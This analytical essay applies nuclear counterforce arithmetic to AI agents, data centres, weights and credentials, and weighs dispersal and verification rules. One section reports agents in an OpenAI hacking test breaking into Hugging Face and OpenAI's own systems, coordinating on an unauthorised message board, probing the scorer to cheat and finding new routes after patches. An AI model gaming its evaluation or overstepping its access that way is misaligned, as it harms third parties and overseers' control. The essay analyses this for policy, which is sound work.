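By late November 2026 the Trump administration had apparently announced no decision to put several warheads back on silo missiles. On 3 March, a month after New START expired, the air force flew a Minuteman III with two unarmed reentry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test shows that the missile can still release more than one vehicle, but it is weak evidence of a plan to deploy it that way, because the air force also flew a Minuteman III with three in August 2020, while the treaty was in force. The air force tested another Minuteman on 17 November 2026 and said that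 the launch had been "scheduled years ago" (Cook 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

The choice will come up again with Sentinel, the missile meant to replace Minuteman. In 2024 the Pentagon acknowledged that Sentinel would cost 81 percent more than planned and withdrew the programme's approval to enter full development. A new decision on that approval was due by the end of 2026, according to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026).

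The air force has said it plans to put one warhead on each Sentinel, but it has not said how many the missile could carry. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may be able to carry two. The planned reentry vehicle is larger than the type that a Minuteman can carry three of, and drawings in a 2020 air force briefing show two of the planned vehicles. With two warheads on each missile, the exchange ratio would be 1.6 for an attack with one warhead per silo and 0.96 for an attack with two, the same as for a half-reloaded Minuteman force.

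The plans for the silos are also unsettled. The air force had hoped to reuse the old ones, found them too worn or too costly to convert, and now plans to build 450 new ones. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that about 120 of the 450 could be on land the air force would have to buy. These would not add to the number of targets once the old silos had closed. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* says the final environmental review is expected in spring 2028. To put more warheads on land without making each silo a more valuable target, the United States would need more than 450 silos, and construction is what has made Sentinel so expensive.

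### A third country

The warhead-to-target ratio was designed for two sides. Suppose three countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos. Between any two of them, the ratio is 1. But if two attack the third together, they have 2,000 warheads for its 1,000 silos, a ratio of 2, and at a kill probability of 0.8 they leave it with about 40 missiles. The exchange ratio is still poor, at 0.48 missiles destroyed per warhead used, but the third country is almost disarmed. To bring the warhead-to-target ratio back to 1 against both rivals, a country would need two aim points for every warhead, for example an empty silo for each full one, and would have to keep its rivals from knowing which silos were full.

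The three countries cannot solve this by adding warheads. If country A has as many as B and C combined, and B has as many as A and C combined, then C must have none. So the three cannot all reach the goal CSIS proposes for the United States, which is to cover both rivals at once.

A third country can also make an attack less attractive. In the earlier duels, A had nothing left after attacking all of B's single-warhead missiles, but kept 800 warheads after attacking B's ten-warhead ones. If a third country, C, also has 1,000 warheads, A would have no missiles left to deter C after attacking the single-warhead missiles, but would be nearly level with C after attacking the ten-warhead ones. Single-warhead missiles therefore protect B better when A also has to worry about C. Attacking ten-warhead missiles would still be risky for A, because C could then use 160 warheads to destroy most of A's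 remaining 800.

Russia has 1,092 ICBM warheads, or 2.7 for each of the 400 American missiles. Adding all of China's warheads, which Kang puts at more than 600 in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, would raise the ratio to about 4.2, not far below the Soviet figure of 1983. That is a worst case, since many Chinese warheads are not on ICBMs and the two governments would have to plan a nuclear attack together. Putting several warheads back on each Minuteman missile would not lower the ratio, because the number of American silos would stay the same.

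It would, however, change how Russia sees the American force. The United States now has 400 ICBM warheads, or 3.2 for each of Russia's 126 silos. Loading 400 more would raise that to 6.3, even if American planners intended all the new ones for China. Russian planners could not verify that intention, and Minuteman missiles fired at China would fly over Russia.

A treaty among the United States, Russia and China seems distant. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms control talks. China has long held that the United States and Russia, which have over 5,000 warheads each, should make large cuts before it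 accepts limits.

A new ban on MIRVed ICBMs would also be hard to negotiate. Russia would have to give up the missiles that carry more than nine-tenths of its ICBM warheads, or reduce them to one warhead each. The United States has no MIRVed ICBMs deployed and could offer only to forgo reloading. Russia already knows that the spare warheads exist, so the United States could offer to destroy them, or the fittings that hold them, without first putting them in silos. This weakens an argument that a supporter of reloading might make, that the United States should deploy the extra warheads first to have something to bargain with. The Scowcroft Commission made a similar argument about the MX.

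## What would count as a multiple-warhead missile among AI agents

Some AI systems might resemble a MIRVed missile in a silo, which is both a powerful weapon and an easy target. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser and nobody directing each step. One company can run thousands of agents at once, and some can now break into other organisations' computers. The danger in a crisis depends partly on how concentrated the agents are, as it does with warheads.

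### Four conditions

An AI asset corresponds to a MIRVed missile in a silo if it meets four conditions:

1. It can strike many separate targets.
2. Losing it would remove much of its owner's striking power.
3. An opponent can find it and disable it at modest cost.
4. It can disable the opponent's comparable assets first.

Striking power here means the ability to damage or disable an opponent's systems. All four conditions must hold, because together they produce the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. A power station is valuable, exposed and hard to replace, but it can't attack the enemy's power stations. Its owner may fear an attack, but can't prevent one by using the power station first.

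The counterpart of a multiple-warhead missile would be a data centre, model or operator account whose loss would simultaneously disable many agents capable of striking. If a million people each run one agent on a laptop, an attacker who disables a laptop stops only one agent, so these agents resemble single-warhead missiles. A thousand agents in one building would not qualify either if they only answer customers' emails, because they have no striking power.

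### What copies do to the exchange ratio

A destroyed warhead is gone, but a stopped agent can often start again on another computer from a saved copy. Suppose a share s of the lost capacity can resume elsewhere. The exchange-ratio formula can allow for this by replacing m, the number of warheads on the missile under attack, with m(1 − s):

m(1 − s)[1 − (1 − p)^n] / n

A data centre running 1,000 agents, 99 percent of them recoverable, is then worth 10 agents. If an attacker makes two attempts to disable it, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the ratio is 4.8, the same as for two warheads aimed at a ten-warhead missile. If 99.9 percent are recoverable, the data centre is worth one agent and the ratio falls to 0.48. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for a real force of agents.

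The formula also assumes that the attacker uses up the same kind of thing it destroys. That is true of warheads, but an attack on a data centre might use a few drones or months of work by human hackers. If each attempt tied up 50 agents, the ratio would fall from 4.8 to about 0.1.

The correction has the same form as the one for missiles that escape by launching under attack. But such a missile escapes only if a leader decides to fire it within minutes. An agent can restart after the attack without anyone having retaliated, so leaders have more time to think.

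The software is easy to copy, but a copy also needs computing power, which may run out. Suppose a company has ten data centres, each with room for 1,000 agents and each running 900.

| Data centres destroyed | Agents stopped | Agents that can resume | Recoverable share | Agents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 800 | 44% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4,500 | 500 | 11% | 4,000 |

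If an attacker destroys one data centre, the owner loses no agents, because the other nine have exactly enough room for them all. The owner loses 1,000 agents for each further data centre destroyed. Spare capacity therefore protects well only against small attacks, which could push a determined attacker to attack every data centre at once.

The owner could also make room by stopping less important work. If the agents that matter in a conflict use only 1 percent of a company's computing power, the company could probably restart them even after losing most of its data centres. The share of agents it can recover also depends on how much time it has, because agents that take a week to restart don't help in a crisis that lasts a day.

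### Three candidates

The table applies the four conditions to the likeliest kinds of concentrated asset.

| Asset | Can strike many targets | Loss removes much of owner's power | Opponent can find and disable it cheaply | Can disable rivals' equivalents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Yes, through its agents | Sometimes, for a single company | Easy to find; the attack could start a war | Not demonstrated |
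| Model weights | Yes, when running | Rarely, if there are copies | No, unless every copy shares a flaw | Not demonstrated |
| Operator account or shared credential | Yes, through its agents | Yes, but often briefly | Easy for the provider, harder for an opponent | Not demonstrated |

### A large data centre

The data centre comes closest to a multiple-warhead missile. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest one has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, though the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon owns the site, at New Carlisle, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it.

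The share of its computing power that a developer would lose with its largest site depends on how much it has elsewhere. The table below combines Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites with the developer totals in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gives computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it.

| Developer, December 2025 | Total computing power used | Large site | Site's share |
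|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 or Colossus 2, each 280,000 | 46% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Stargate Abilene, 250,000 | 14% |

These shares are rough estimates. Anthropic's could be anywhere from 27 to 56 percent because of the uncertainty in its total alone, and SpaceXAI's assumes that the company was using both of its sites itself. OpenAI also shared a larger site with Microsoft, and if OpenAI had used all of it, that site would have made up 21 percent of its total. Even so, there is a clear difference between a company that would lose nearly half its computing power with one site and one that would lose about a fifth at most.

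For a country, the loss would be much smaller. In March 2026, New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 3.4 percent of the world's AI computing power on Epoch AI's figures. That is similar to one American missile submarine's share of the submarine warheads in 1983. All the data centres in Epoch AI's dataset together made up about 26 percent of the world total, so destroying them all would leave nearly three-quarters intact. Much of the rest is in smaller sites and belongs to other firms, but agents can run there if the owners allow it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

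A few companies decide who gets that capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their data centres are spread out, so they are not a single target for a bomb. But a developer that had lost its main site might have to rent another from one of these companies, perhaps while that company's government needed the same chips.

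Location matters more for training a model than for running agents. Training a leading model requires a very large number of chips working closely together. Epoch AI notes that developers have linked several campuses into one cluster, but that this is uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. Separate agents don't need to be close together, so destroying a large data centre could delay a training project for months while many of the owner's existing agents kept running elsewhere.

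### What the strikes on Amazon's data centres showed

Attackers have already found data centres easy to reach. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain (Associated Press, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their cooling equipment is often exposed, so an attacker may be able to shut one down without hitting the computers.

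The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region, but the Associated Press described the disruption as localised and limited. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that Amazon had arranged its services so that losing one data centre would matter little, but losing several in the same area might leave too little capacity for the work. The table of ten data centres shows the same pattern. Amazon keeps the sites in a region physically apart, but within 100 kilometres of each other. This is a sensible precaution against a fire or a power failure, but it offers less protection against an attack by a country with many drones.

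In September 2026, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the three zones in its UAE region, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers with a copy in another region could start again there. By then the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect servers much as a silo protects a missile, though they would still need power and cooling from outside.

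The strikes are good evidence that an opponent can find and disable a data centre, but they do little to show that it has a reason to strike first. The American military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence work with Claude, but Kahn reports that nobody outside knows whether the strikes affected it. Even if they did, they left American aircraft and missiles untouched. The attacker also risked less partly because the sites were in the Gulf. Bombing New Carlisle would mean attacking the territory of a country with nuclear weapons, and the likely response would do the attacker great harm.

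### A set of model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Every agent that uses the same model runs on a copy of the same weights, so thousands of agents can run on copies of a single file. This makes the file look like an obvious target.

But an owner can keep the weights file in several places, and an attacker would have to destroy every copy. Stealing the weights would not help either, because the thief would gain striking power without taking any from the owner. An attack on a silo has no equivalent of this. If the owner had only one copy of a newly trained model, destroying it would be a serious loss, but the owner could avoid that by making a backup.

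A shared flaw is more worrying. If an opponent found an input that made a model stop working or misbehave, it might affect every agent running that model. Spreading the agents over a hundred data centres would then give no protection. Bunn and Tsipis raised a similar problem about missiles, where an error in the gravity data could make a whole salvo miss. With AI, the defender would have the shared flaw, which could turn a widely dispersed force into one target. An owner that used several different models would be less exposed.

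### An operator account or shared credential

A business usually runs its agents through an account with an AI provider or a cloud company. The agents may also share a credential, such as a password or digital key, that lets them use other services. Suspending the account or revoking the credential can stop all of them within minutes without damaging any computer.

Providers can do this with almost no effort, but a hostile government would have to persuade the provider, steal its administrative access, or break the system that checks credentials. The damage from such an attack can spread further than a bomb's. The Associated Press contrasts the limited effect of the Iranian strikes with earlier software failures at Amazon, which caused outages around the world. If a company's agents all depend on one login system, that system may be a better target than any of its data centres.

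The loss may not last, because the operator can often get a new credential, open another account or move to another provider. How quickly it can do so determines the recoverable share. An operator with contracts at three providers and its own copy of its data might recover within hours, while one that depends on a model only one company offers might not recover at all.

### The attack on Hugging Face

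A case from July 2026 shows why many agents acting together do not necessarily amount to a MIRVed missile. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, agents in the tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. Those that did were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

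The agents put most of their effort into one company, and in that respect they resembled an MRV, whose warheads all fall around one place. But they could strike more than one target. According to OpenAI's own report, they misused accounts at other services and attacked OpenAI's research systems. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the same number of agents could not have attacked many companies separately.

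The agents also depended heavily on one owner. OpenAI began to contain the activity on 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down all known work using the family of internal models that did most of the damage and had locked up their weights. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use. OpenAI could stop the agents, but even with full access to its own systems it needed more than a week to find everything. An outsider would probably have done much worse. The attack had largely ended before containment began, because many of the agents' runs had finished on 12 July.

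Disabling a single agent would have had less effect. One agent coordinated much of the work, and METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. But it had taken over from the agent that started the message board, and many other agents were already working on the same projects. Losing it would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

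Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. It could not disable the agents at their source, because it did not know where they came from. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The attack also fails the last condition, which matters most for crisis stability. Hugging Face had no rival force of agents for OpenAI's agents to disable, and neither company was waiting to see whether the other would strike. Still, OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Other agents, starting from inside OpenAI's research environment, later gained administrator control over part of it while it was running agents. If agents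 can do this, a future attack on a rival's agents is plausible. Disabling most of them at once would be a much larger step, and nobody has shown that it is possible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal about attacks on AI projects treats their vulnerability as a useful deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI far more capable than people. If a state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back.

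The three argue that the leading states are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and agreeing on which AI projects are threatening and which are ordinary uses. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

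MAIM's reliance on vulnerable data centres is compatible with the argument about MIRVs, in which vulnerable weapons make a crisis more dangerous, if the data centres are not themselves the weapons that would retaliate. Under mutual assured destruction, the vulnerability of cities helped to deter war, while the missiles that protected them were supposed to survive. MAIM gives data centres the role of cities, so it depends on each state keeping its means of sabotage elsewhere, for example in its intelligence services, aircraft and missiles.

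Critics have questioned whether the result would be stable. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to the comparison with mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack a rival for building advanced AI. A state that believes its rival is close to success therefore has a reason to act early. This objection seems right, and the danger it describes differs from Schelling's reciprocal fear, because a state that is falling behind may strike even if it is certain that its rival has no plan to attack.

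Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state counts a rival's success as a loss of 100 and sabotage, including the likely retaliation, as a loss of 20. If sabotage always works, the state does better to attack once it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 20 percent. If it can act secretly and expects to lose only 5, the threshold falls to 5 percent. A smaller expected loss from sabotage makes the threat more believable, but it also makes an attack on a harmless project more likely. If copies and spare computing power mean that sabotage works only half the time, the thresholds double to 40 and 10 percent.

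States would also have to judge that chance from outside. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that they could easily get it wrong, because chip counts and data centre size are poor guides to a project's capability. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack, and a missed breakthrough would mean the threat had failed. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the proposal sets its limit too late and that states need a clear, earlier one. An earlier limit would leave more time to check an alarm, but it would also forbid more projects.

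Supporters of MAIM can reply that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that a government may hold back because it is unsure what its rivals know. That defence is reasonable as long as sabotage depends on forces outside the data centre. But if agents in the data centre became a state's main means of sabotaging its rivals, the data centre would be both weapon and target. Each side could then protect its own agents by disabling the other's first, so MAIM would reward striking first, as critics said MIRVs did.

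### Unknown attackers, repairs and patches

Satellites can usually show where a missile came from, but a cyberattack may have no clear origin, as Hugging Face found. In a crisis between states, an attacker might hope to escape retaliation, which makes striking first more attractive. The victim might also blame the wrong country, or a third country might imitate one rival to provoke the other. But a government that does not know who attacked it has good reason to wait, and waiting is easier if most of its capacity can resume.

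Much of the damage from a cyberattack is also reversible. **OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face** reports that Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. A temporary loss is worth less to an attacker than a destroyed silo, unless the attacker can use the time to do something permanent. A state that disabled its rival's agents for two days would gain little from that alone, but it might gain a great deal if it also attacked with conventional forces in that time.

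Software flaws add a reason to hurry that missiles do not, because a secret flaw becomes useless once the defender patches it, while a warhead works as well next year as it does today. A government that holds such a flaw has to use it before it is patched or lose it, even if nobody is about to attack. The flaw may also work against every unpatched system at once, with almost no extra effort for each target. Patching takes away that weapon, but it may not stop a capable attacker for long. OpenAI blocked one route that its agents had used on 5 and 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, but the agents had found another route by 9 July.

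## What a single-warhead rule would limit in AI, and whether it could hold

START II would have limited an attacker to destroying one warhead per silo. An equivalent rule for AI would limit how many agents with striking power an opponent could stop with one successful attack. The limit could apply to each data centre where agents run, each credential they use to enter other systems, or each operator they belong to.

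| Candidate rule | What inspectors would count | Ratio it improves | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread computing power over more sites | AI chips at each site | Both, against attacks on buildings | Foreign governments, if the sites are large |
| Limit the outside systems that one agent or credential can reach | Systems that each credential opens | Exchange ratio, if the credentials are independent | The operator, the provider and the systems' owners |
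| Limit the agents with offensive tools that one operator runs | Such agents running at once | Exchange ratio; the warhead-to-target ratio only with a national limit too | The provider, if it hosts the model |

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use the first or the third to make a crisis safer. Both are inferences from the missile case. Published versions of the second are meant to prevent accidents and misuse rather than to reassure a rival government.

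### More sites for the same computing power

In the earlier example of ten data centres, an attacker who destroyed five put 4,000 of the company's 9,000 agents out of action. Suppose the company instead had 100 data centres, each with room for 100 agents and running 90. If an attacker destroyed five, the other 95 could still run all 9,000 agents. The attacker would have to destroy 50 to put 4,000 out of action.

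This protects only against attacks on buildings, not against an intruder who breaks into a control system that all 100 sites share.

The rule would also have to count the right thing. A limit on the number of data centres would repeat the mistake of the launcher limits, because every company would build the largest ones it could. A limit on each site's electricity supply would be better, but a company could get around it by using chips that run more agents per megawatt or by dividing one campus into ten legally separate sites that share a power line.

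A limit on the share of a company's computing power at one site would favour the largest companies. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, a 20 percent limit would have allowed OpenAI's Abilene site, with the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips, but forbidden SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites, with 280,000 each. The share measures how much a company depends on a site, but a country's loss depends on the number of chips there.

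One proposal already has a loophole of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this limit counts processing speed but not memory. Fifty older A100 chips stay just under the limit but have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman would limit memory as well.

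Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the siting of leading data centres as a strategic choice. A site abroad gives an attacker another target to hit, but perhaps an easy one. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE, but did not carry out the threat.

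### What dispersal costs

Training a large model normally requires its chips to be close together, because they exchange data after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. One family of these methods is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training).

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports similar model quality with 1/400 of the usual bandwidth. The training sites exchange only part of the model at a time, in compressed form, and keep training while the data travels. In tests for *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), distant sites trained a model about as fast as a single site. The ordinary method was at least 10 to 20 times slower when the chips were far apart.

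*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such model, with 12 billion weights, that was trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If one site fails, the run loses only that site's latest work. This would help a company that feared an attack.

Rahman simulated a much harsher case, in which no site has more than the computing power of 16 H100s and the sites connect over 100-megabit internet. The table shows the cheapest way to exceed three thresholds, either in law or proposed, for the number of arithmetic operations. The last column combines Rahman's two efficiency figures to compare each setup with a single well-planned site that produces an equally good model.

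| Training threshold | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Computing power used, compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, treaty limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 times |
| 10^25, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 4.3 times |
| 10^26, California law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 12 times |

Rahman puts the cost of the middle case at about three times that of a single site. The last column is higher because it also includes a loss of quality. Each small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model for longer brings diminishing returns.

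The figures for the largest run are very uncertain. The largest published model trained by these methods used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 as many as that run, and Rahman's estimates rely on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

A rule meant to protect agents would not require such small sites, and it might not have to cover training. Separate agents can run far apart, so dispersing them should cost less than dispersing a training run, though none of these studies compared the two costs. A government could let companies train models at a few large sites and require them to spread out the agents that can strike.

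### Limiting what one agent can reach

A credential that gives access to 50 outside systems resembles a missile with many warheads. An opponent who gets it revoked cuts the operator off from all 50. If the operator instead has 50 independent credentials for one system each, getting one revoked cuts it off from only one system.

Engineers already recommend restrictions of this kind. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes permissions that specify which tools an agent may use, on what and when, and whether a person must approve. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds a record of past decisions that the system can extend but not rewrite. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a narrow scope for agents doing simple jobs such as customer service, while acknowledging that it makes them less useful. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a legal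 maximum on how much agency, or capacity to act independently, developers may give a system, though this would not limit the number of agents.

These are sensible safeguards against an agent that misbehaves or a thief who steals its credential. They would do little to reassure a rival, because permissions restrict an agent only on systems it enters legitimately. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's machines. A foreign government would also have to trust the operator's account of what its agents were allowed to do.

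A limit on reach also encourages operators to start more agents. If each agent could reach only one system, an operator who wanted to reach 1,000 systems would start 1,000 agents. A similar response helped in the missile case because each new single-warhead missile in a silo gave the attacker another place to hit, but 1,000 new agents in the same data centre would not add any.

### Counting agents with offensive tools

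If a rule cut an operator from 10,000 offensive agents to 100, suspending its account would stop only 100. But a country could license 100 such operators and have 10,000 agents again. The exchange ratio would improve, because an opponent would need to disable 100 accounts instead of one, but the opponent would still face 10,000 agents. Lowering the warhead-to-target ratio would require a national limit on agents as well.

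Agents are also harder to count than warheads, because one agent can start others to share its work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token, a common digital pass, cannot link these sub-agents to the agent that created them. It suggests giving agents IDs that could make this link. *SAGA* (2025) describes a provider-run registry that ties each agent to a user and a device.

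A registry could count the agents that users chose to register, but it might create a new target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to find particular agents. If agents also needed the registry to communicate, an attacker who disabled it might stop many of them at once.

Even an accurate count could mislead, since one agent with a strong model may do more damage than 100 with weak ones. The term "offensive tools" is also vague, because defenders use many of the same programs as attackers to find weaknesses.

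A foreign government would have great difficulty checking the number. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check each other's use of AI:

- security features inside chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work

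Baker and colleagues designed these methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller activities could escape notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country may run 1,000 offensive agents and that inspectors can account for 99 percent of the work done by its million chips. The other 1 percent equals the work of 10,000 chips, so at one agent per chip the country could hide 10,000 agents, ten times its limit.

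Chip features and intercepted data might eventually reveal small uses too, but much of the technology does not exist or has had no serious testing. There is some demand for it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

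### How quickly a government could break each rule

Putting extra warheads back on the Minuteman force would take months or years, but an operator with idle chips may need only seconds to start more agents. Suppose two countries each promise to run no more than 1,000 offensive agents but own enough chips for 100,000. Each has to plan for the other running 100,000, since the first sign of a breach might be the attack itself. In a crisis, each would have a reason to break the limit before the other did, as with uploading warheads.

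An operator can widen an agent's permissions just as quickly. Moving chips takes longer. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives countries 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities, and they think it could take longer if the facilities had to be expanded. Undoing a dispersal would probably take about as long, and satellites might detect any construction. A limit on the size of sites would therefore give more warning of a breach than the other two rules.

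An exemption for training would weaken that advantage. The same chips can train a model or run agents, so a government could quickly fill a large training site with agents during a crisis. The site would then be both a powerful weapon and an attractive target.

Rahman discusses slowing this down with chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. Existing chips lack this feature. It would let whoever controlled the licences stop a country's agents everywhere, so the licensing system could become a better target than any data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement of this kind. That would protect against abuse by a single government, but not necessarily against an attacker who compromised the licensing system.

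### The case for a few large sites

Some proposed AI treaties would concentrate chips rather than disperse them. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people, would require countries to move their chips into fewer facilities if inspectors asked. They write that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", but concentrating chips also makes a site a more attractive target for an enemy.

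*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains how dispersal could weaken oversight. A developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the size that regulators monitor. If a model were trained or run on a network of volunteers' computers, there might be nobody able to switch it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

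Oversight also includes a company's ability to stop its own agents. OpenAI needed more than a week to find all the uses of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. It would probably have needed longer if the agents had been running at 100 sites owned by other companies.

But dispersed sites can still be large enough to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site had the equivalent of about 690,000 in March 2026. Dividing it into 69 sites of 10,000 would give an attacker 69 targets instead of one, and intelligence services could probably still find each of them. Dispersal would interfere with detection much more if the sites were smaller than that.

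Inspectors would still have more work. Rahman cites the nuclear arms control precedent of 18 short-notice inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit each of five sites three or four times a year, but each of 100 sites only once every five or six years. If they chose 18 of the 100 at random each year, a cheating site would have an 18 percent chance of a visit that year.

Better algorithms could also make this compromise temporary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 14 H100s six years from now. Inspectors would then have to look for very small sites, whether or not a treaty had encouraged dispersal.

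In one proposal that Rahman recommends, a chip answers a coded signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within a millisecond shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Inspectors could use this to find undeclared chips and to confirm that a country had spread out its declared ones. But most existing chips could not do it. Rahman expects a chip registry with location checks to be highly effective against private companies but only moderately effective against states, and rates no other measure higher against states.

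A supporter of large sites can also argue that destroying them achieves less than it seems. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* assumes that a few dozen sites will hold most of each country's computing power. In its model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of the present total still barely delays the most advanced AI, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Even the heaviest attacks, if they begin in the last year of development, delay it by at most three years. This weakens the case for dispersing sites to protect long-term development. It matters less in a crisis, when a government that fears an imminent attack might be satisfied with stopping its rival's agents for a day.

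### Who would give up more

START II was hard to ratify partly because it banned the main part of Russia's arsenal. A limit on large data centres would fall mainly on the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* estimates that China would have to destroy significantly more targets than the United States would in a similar attack, so American leaders might see little reason to make their own sites smaller. Dispersing chips across smaller sites is also inefficient, and the lost computing power would hurt China more because it has fewer chips.

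A limit that relied on model providers would also restrain companies that sell access to their models much more than those that publish the weights for anyone to run. Each government would probably ask to exempt whatever it was strongest in, as Washington did with submarine missiles.

The two governments have not announced any talks on such limits. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures include no enforcement or verification and are not arms control. The reporting channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

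At their meeting in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). This might slow a hasty attack, but it would not reduce the number of agents available for one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a person had really made the decision.

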